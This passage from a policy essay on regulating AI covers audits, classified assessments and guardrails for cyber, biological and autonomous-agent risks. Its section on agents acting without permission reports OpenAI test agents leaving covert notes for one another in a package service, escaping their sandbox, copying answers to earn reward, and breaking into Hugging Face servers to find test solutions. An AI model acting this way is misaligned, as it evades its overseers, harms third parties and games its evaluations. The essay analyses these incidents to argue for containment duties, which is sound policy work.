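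The first audits and risk assessments came out in November 2024, about 15 months after the platforms completed the assessments. In that period, a platform can redesign its feed several times, and an AI developer would probably replace its best model.

A group of civil-society organisations coordinated by the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office reviewed the risk assessments in 2025. It found that platforms concentrated on harmful material posted by users and paid much less attention to risks from their own design, such as how they recommend posts. The platforms also disclosed too little data for outsiders to judge whether their countermeasures worked. AI developers could easily write at length about malicious users and only briefly about how their own agents might escape a test.

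The audits didn't make up for these gaps. The law has no detailed standard for a good risk assessment, and auditors relied partly on benchmarks the platforms supplied. An auditor could confirm that a platform had held meetings, listed its risks and recorded its decisions without establishing that it had judged the risks correctly. Some auditors also gave no opinion on duties the Commission was already investigating, which were often the most important.

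In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertisement archive and researchers' access to data. This was its first fine under the Act, and it came from an investigation it had opened in December 2023, before any of these audits existed. An audit may give a regulator useful leads, but a regulator without its own investigators would have had to wait for the platform's auditor.

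Still, the audits let researchers compare what different platforms regard as a risk, and each new report makes it harder for a platform to quietly abandon an earlier commitment. A law for system-level AI assessments could keep these benefits and avoid their worst weakness by specifying what an assessment must contain, such as a baseline, a range for each estimate and the data behind it.

### Reducing conflicts of interest

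An auditor that depends on its client for future work can lose money by being honest. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $2 million a year, and has a 95% chance of rehiring it after a favourable report but only a 50% chance after a critical one. The critical report costs the auditor $900,000 in expected fees for the following year alone (0.45 × $2 million). A rule against paying auditors by result, such as the one in Illinois, doesn't affect this loss.

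The best evidence on how to remove auditors' conflict of interest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported in 2013 on an experiment with 473 factories. About half got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the readings, and in the second year the assigned auditors earned more for accuracy. Under the normal system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true emissions were higher. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and their factories went on to pollute less.

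The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. A pollution reading is also far easier for a second person to repeat than a judgement about a company's safety culture. Even so, the experiment is much stronger evidence than anything available for AI audits, and a state could copy its main features. Illinois already charges large developers to cover the cost of administering its law. It could collect audit fees in the same way and draw an auditor for each company from a list of qualified firms.

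Pooled fees and assignment by a regulator work best together. Even with pooled fees, a developer that chose its own auditor could pick the most lenient one. A random draw is better than letting the regulator choose freely, because the regulator might favour an auditor that shared its views. The main difficulty is that few organisations can test a frontier model, and some of them already work for developers.

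Rotating auditors limits how long a friendly relationship between auditor and company can last, but each new auditor has to learn the company's systems from scratch. Because there are so few qualified auditors, requiring a new lead auditor every few years would probably be more practical than requiring a new audit firm.

**Liability** gives an auditor something to lose from a false report, but it isn't reliable alone. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. The prospect of ruin didn't prevent the failures that destroyed the firm two years later. Unlimited liability would also drive away small non-profit testers. A regulator could limit liability to auditors who were reckless or concealed a finding.

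Accreditation does more to address auditors' incompetence than their dependence on the companies they audit. SB 813 could develop into a real accreditation system, while AB 1405's registry mostly records what auditors report about themselves. California also lets licensed accountants follow their profession's independence rules. Those rules are well developed, but an accounting licence doesn't show that anyone in the firm can get past a model's filters.

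**Publishing audit reports** is the cheapest remedy, and it helps the others work because rival auditors and former employees can spot mistakes. The public version should at least include the auditor's opinion, the method, who paid for the audit, and what the auditor couldn't see. For performance audits, it could give the share of attacks that succeeded without describing how any of them worked.

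A regulator with little money should probably begin with random assignment and publication. It could then repeat a small sample of audits, as the Gujarat experiment did, and strike off auditors whose results the repeat audits didn't confirm.

### Checking a classified assessment

These remedies assume that most of the auditor's findings can be made public. Most findings about the NSA's assessments of cyber capabilities can't be, but those assessments need a check at least as much because the agency has its own uses for the models. Their auditor would need a security clearance and the right to publish a conclusion.

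The United States has checked the NSA this way before. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body with access to classified files, reported on the agency's bulk collection of telephone records. Officials had defended the programme as a protection against terrorism. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year.

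In Britain, the barrister David Anderson led a security-cleared team that studied about 60 secret cases in 2016. He published a verdict on each of four surveillance powers, finding the operational case proven for three and not yet proven for the fourth. From both reviews, the public learned whether the secret evidence supported the government's claims, though most of that evidence stayed secret.

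A cleared auditor of AI assessments would have an easier job in one respect, because tests of a model can be repeated. Suppose the NSA assesses 20 models in a year and seriously misjudges four of them. An auditor who repeated five assessments chosen at random would have a 72% chance of including at least one of those four, and repeating ten would raise the chance to 96%. To recognise a mistake, the auditor would need some tests of its own and should finish them before learning the NSA's result.

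The agency could also make its past decisions easier to check by publishing a hash of the tests, the threshold and the result before each one, as Anthropic does for unrepaired flaws. Once vendors had fixed the flaws used in the tests, the agency could release the material for anyone to check against the hash. This would prevent officials from changing the threshold afterwards to suit a favoured company, though it wouldn't show that the decision was right.

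An audit also needs a known rule to judge the decision by. An auditor with a security clearance could check whether officials had followed the White House's unpublished framework, but a favourable finding would mean little to a company that didn't know what the framework required.

The auditor also has to be hard to remove. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the oversight board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. The board had the same weakness as an evaluator whom a company can dismiss. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, is better protected because its head serves a 15-year term and only Congress can remove them. But intelligence agencies have often resisted its requests for information. Congress would have to give it an explicit right to see the NSA's tests and results, and money to hire people who can repeat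 the tests.

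## Does the answer differ for cyberattacks, biological weapons and agents that act without permission?

Lawmakers have to choose a suitable safeguard for each danger before an auditor can check whether it works. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* describes a draft bill that would let the American government block a model's release if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The same rule would apply whether the threat came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system beyond human control. A single threshold for the size of the harm is reasonable, but blocking a release would do much more good against some of these dangers than against others. Five conditions explain most of the difference.

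| Condition | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Agents acting without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do defenders need the same capability? | Usually | Rarely | Developers need it for testing |
| How fast can defences improve? | Hours for a small website, years for old industrial equipment | Months for a new vaccine | Days or weeks for better containment |
| How soon do substitutes appear? | Within months | Probably within months for advice, but laboratory skill and materials remain scarce | Irrelevant, since no attacker is looking for one |
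| Can the harm be reversed? | Often | Often not, if the disease is contagious | Often, as with other break-ins |
| Is there a malicious user? | Yes | Yes | No |

### Cyberattacks

Defenders and attackers can use the same model to find the same flaw, but only the defender can remove it. In a small example reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026), Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that ChatGPT Work took about 15 minutes to find 13 weaknesses in his personal website and another hour to deal with them. A criminal with the same list could have used it only until Brockman made the repairs. When repairs are this quick, giving defenders the model is better than keeping it from everyone.

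A personal website is about the easiest system to repair, because one person owns it and no patient depends on it. Most repairs take much longer. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that using AI to find flaws protects key services only when the affected systems can be identified and fixes can be deployed.

Old industrial equipment often fails that test. The controllers that run pumps and turbines can stay in service for decades, and their makers may have stopped issuing patches. Even when a patch exists, the operator may have to shut down the plant to install it. An attacker could exploit a newly discovered flaw the same day, while the operator might be unable to fix it for years. Few people have a legitimate need to write attacks on this equipment, so a strict guardrail on such requests would block few defenders.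 Anthropic already reserves attack tests on systems such as power grids for its highest access tier.

The harm from cyberattacks also can't always be reversed. A hospital can restore its files from backups, but it can't retrieve stolen patient records. In June 2024, a ransomware attack hit Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals. A hospital trust later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. Still, most cyberattacks do limited damage, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. Because open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, a regulator should generally favour access for defenders and use restrictions to give them a head start.

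### Biological weapons

Most people who protect the public from disease don't need to know how to make a biological weapon. A hospital laboratory has to recognise a pathogen, a doctor has to treat the patient, and a health department has to trace the spread. Instructions for making the pathogen more contagious wouldn't help any of them. Vaccine researchers are the main exception, because they sometimes grow dangerous viruses or study how mutations help a virus escape immunity. But there are far fewer of them than programmers who need to find flaws in their own code.

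Defences also improve more slowly against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and the first Western regulators authorised a vaccine that December. This was a record, but the disease had already killed about 1.5 million people. A vaccine also can't undo infections, and nobody can recall a contagious virus. Biological weapons that rarely spread from person to person do more limited harm. The anthrax letters of 2001, for example, killed five people in the United States. The strictest guardrails should therefore cover work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

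The number of false blocks that is acceptable depends heavily on how much harm an attack could do. In the earlier base-rate example, the stricter filter blocked about 250 more legitimate requests for each additional attacker request it stopped. If each false block costs a researcher $1,000 in lost time, stopping one more attacker request costs about $250,000. For a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion, the stricter filter is worthwhile if the answer it withholds would have more than a one-in-40-million chance of causing the pandemic. For a cyberattack that would cost $10 million, the chance would have to be above one in 40.

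A regulator could use this argument to justify making models refuse almost any question about viruses, even ones that textbooks answer, because nobody can measure a probability of one in 40 million. The relevant measure is how much the model raises the probability, which depends on whether its advice helps people succeed in a laboratory.

The best public evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together stood in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

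So few participants succeeded that the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, so the models could have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The trial tested models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It also can't show how much a model would help a trained virologist. It is still good evidence that models with strong scores on written biology tests didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers.

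Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June 2026, gives more reason to worry about skilled users. It concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The first finding is consistent with the trial, because a state laboratory already has the staff and equipment that novices lack, and may need only a better idea. However, both judgements are the developer's own, and no one has published a randomised laboratory trial with a 2026 model. The case for strict guardrails in biology therefore relies more on how much harm a successful attack would do, and how few defenders the guardrails would hinder, than on proof that current models make such an attack likely.

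Guardrails on hosted models will achieve less as open-weight models improve, but developers can apply some restrictions before publishing the weights. For example, the Arc Institute, a research organisation, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, an open-weight genome model it released in 2025. This limited what the model learned about those viruses, though someone with suitable data and expertise could train it further.

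### Screening DNA orders

Someone who has obtained dangerous advice from a model still needs materials. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can screen each order. Software compares the requested sequence with known sequences from dangerous organisms, and staff check the customer's identity. If the software finds a match, an expert reviews the order and may ask what the work is for and whether the laboratory has the right permits. The company then fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities.

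Screening DNA orders is a system-level measure, so attackers can't avoid it by switching AI models. It also has little effect on defenders, since a vaccine laboratory can explain its order and receive the DNA.

Gene synthesis screening doesn't cover the whole market, though. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that says it represents about 80% of the world market, have promised to screen orders and customers. If their screening caught 95% of dangerous orders and no other company screened, it would stop 76% of dangerous buyers who chose a company at random (0.95 × 0.8), but none who deliberately chose a company that doesn't screen. If every company had to meet the same standard, screening would stop 95% of both groups.

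Even companies that screen orders can miss dangerous ones. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments related to the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 supplied them. The buyers were genuine biosecurity researchers, so a customer check might reasonably have passed them, but the result suggests the sequence checks were weak. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to work. Screening can improve much faster than a vaccine can, provided every company installs the update.

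American law hasn't closed the gap. Under a 2024 federal framework, researchers with federal funding were to buy from companies that screen, but a presidential order in May 2025 called for the framework's revision. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in the US Senate on 29 January 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Secretary to make gene synthesis companies screen orders and customers, according to Bergeson and Hutton (2026) in *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the bill, says the duty would apply to every company selling to American customers.

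The bill would also cover companies that sell machines for making DNA, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which in July still listed the bill as introduced. Companies would face random adversarial tests and could lose their certification for failing to comply. These provisions would address both the weakness in the 1918 influenza test and the gap in coverage.

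NTI, a non-profit security organisation, endorses the bill and describes stronger screening as a way to reduce risk in the near term. The alternative, the House Science Committee's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, would support voluntary standards without new regulation. Better standards would help companies that already want to screen, but a dangerous buyer could still buy from one that doesn't. Mandatory screening is therefore the obvious way to make this system-level measure work.

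### Access tiers for biology

Strict guardrails will still block some vaccine researchers, so developers can offer them a separate tier of access. OpenAI announced one with GPT-5 in August 2025, for vetted institutions working in biodefence and the life sciences. For approved institutions, OpenAI removes only the safeguards that would interfere with their biological work.

In one respect, such tiers suit biology better than cybersecurity. American organisations that possess the most dangerous pathogens must register with the federal government, and the FBI vets staff who have access to them. A developer could accept that registration as evidence that a laboratory is legitimate instead of investigating the laboratory itself. But a researcher who designs vaccines entirely on a computer may not be registered, so the developer would also need to accept confirmation from universities or public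 health agencies.

Wrongly giving someone access to a biological tier could be much more harmful than the same mistake in cybersecurity. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the culprit could have passed almost any identity check. Users in a biological tier should therefore get only the help that their approved project needs, with every exchange recorded, and the model should still refuse to give weapon-making instructions. In the earlier calculation, an exemption for verified users was worthwhile if a successful attacker request did less than about 208 times the harm of a false block. The harm from a request that could contribute to a pandemic would far exceed that limit.

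### Agents that act without permission

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked to. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws, and had weakened their safeguards to measure the most they could do. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents could get software packages through an internal service.

The behavior began two months earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that on 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that required online files it couldn't reach, so it tried to get them through the package service. Within days, other agents were leaving notes for one another there, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in the service to reach the public internet. An internal team noticed that month that agents were using the service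 as a message board and going online without permission.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents using this message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the service offline on 4 July, after it failed, and resumed testing three days later. The agents then inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test and broke in to find them. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

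The agents were pursuing a test score rather than trying to cause harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI later found that some training runs had rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools weren't working. In one run, an agent copied the answer from a program it was supposed to recreate and received credit for completing the task.

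Verifying users wouldn't have prevented the breach, because OpenAI ran the test itself. A mandate to filter public products wouldn't have applied to a test that needed those filters switched off. A power to block releases wouldn't have stopped the attack either, because the model that mainly drove it was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

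The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks ordinary security would have been enough. McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, write that large companies failed to take basic precautions when testing AI systems and, because of poor monitoring, didn't discover most of the breaches until long afterwards. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, point to stronger monitoring and sandboxing (running software in an isolated environment). They want new laws to close gaps in existing law and focus on risks these incidents have demonstrated.

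Anthropic's experience supports the argument about monitoring. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity evaluations after OpenAI's disclosure. An error had given Claude internet access in a handful of cases, and some of the resulting breaches dated back to April. KTVU's *AI models breaking into companies without human instruction raises alarm* reports that three companies were affected. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said many security specialists would see the error as sloppy, and that a mainstream security company could face lawsuits for similar mistakes.

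The EFF's argument is somewhat weaker on sandboxing. OpenAI did have an isolated environment, and its agents escaped through a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about. Even a sandbox that held in 99.99% of runs would fail about 14 times in 141,006. In its technical report, OpenAI called the incident as much a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions) as of security. But the alert on 27 June gave staff a chance to act before the attack, and taking an alert seriously is ordinary security practice, so the EFF is right about the most preventable mistake.

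### What containment duties would add

OpenAI has since tightened its rules. CyberScoop reports that the company will restrict network access in tests, isolate risky projects and alert staff to problems within 30 minutes, with an automatic pause if a problem remains unresolved. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* describes combining alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. A legal duty would require similar measures from every developer of sufficiently capable models and prevent them from quietly dropping those measures when a competitor gets ahead.

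The duty should apply before training or testing begins, especially when safeguards are off. It could require the developer to block outside connections by default, have an independent team try to escape from the environment, and keep records the agents can't alter. A named person should have authority to stop a run and should have to explain any decision to continue after a serious alert. The developer should have to find the cause before restarting. OpenAI stopped on 4 July but resumed three days later, which left time for the attack that followed. The developer should also have to notify affected organisations promptly so they can replace stolen credentials.

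Existing rules only partly cover these risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers' safety frameworks to address catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but it doesn't set a standard for containment. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists enforceable containment, mandatory incident reporting and a power to halt deployment among the gaps in Britain's arrangements.

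Unlike most other restrictions, a containment duty doesn't become less effective because malicious users switch models. A malicious user refused by one provider may switch to another model, so the earlier formula for the harm prevented was b(1 − s·r). When a sandbox stops an agent, there is no malicious user to switch, so s is zero and the formula becomes b. The duty therefore prevents its full share of harm from that developer's tests. It wouldn't cover someone running an open-weight agent at home, however, so Hugging Face and other potential targets still need their own defences.

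The main drawback of strict isolation is that it slows research. OpenAI acknowledged that its first emergency controls reduced research speed, and strict isolation would probably be expensive for a university laboratory. It could also make some tests less realistic, since many useful agents need the internet. A regulator could limit these effects by applying the full duty only to models that have shown they can break into networks, and by allowing connections to a short list of approved sites. Isolated tests would still be useful, because replicas can supply most of the targets an agent needs.

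### Choosing when the conditions conflict

A mandate on the model is most useful when few defenders need the capability, defences improve slowly and the harm would be irreversible. Requests for help with a pandemic weapon meet all of these conditions. System-level action is more useful when defenders also need the capability, can fix weaknesses quickly and will soon face attackers who can use substitutes, as with most ordinary software. When an agent acts without permission and no user is malicious, the duty should fall on whoever runs the agent. The two approaches can overlap. DNA screening, for example, is a system-level measure, but governments may need to mandate it to get every company to adopt it.

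A small water company with old pump controllers doesn't fit either pattern. Its defences improve slowly, and contaminated water could kill people, which favours strict guardrails. But its security contractor may need a capable model to find weaknesses, and attackers will probably have an open-weight substitute within months, which favours system-level action. In the KTVU interview, the engineering professor Ahmed Banafa discussed reports of intrusions at about 30 water facilities in Minnesota and nine in Michigan, mostly in smaller communities. He called water systems a "soft target" because they usually have less money for security than banks do. He didn't connect those intrusions to AI models, which is another reason to protect the facilities whatever tools the attackers use.

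Comparing the times, rather than counting the conditions on each side, settles this case. Suppose the company needs five years to replace its controllers, and a restriction delays attackers by seven months. The delay would cover only about 12% of the replacement time (7 of 60 months). However, the company might disconnect the controllers from the internet and train staff to run the pumps by hand within two months, well before the delay ends.

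The regulator should therefore temporarily restrict AI help with attacks on industrial equipment, give the contractor supervised access, and immediately pay for the disconnection and training. If nobody will pay for them, the restriction will only postpone the danger. It would still be useful for a few months, but the regulator shouldn't count on it for the five years that the old controllers remain in use.
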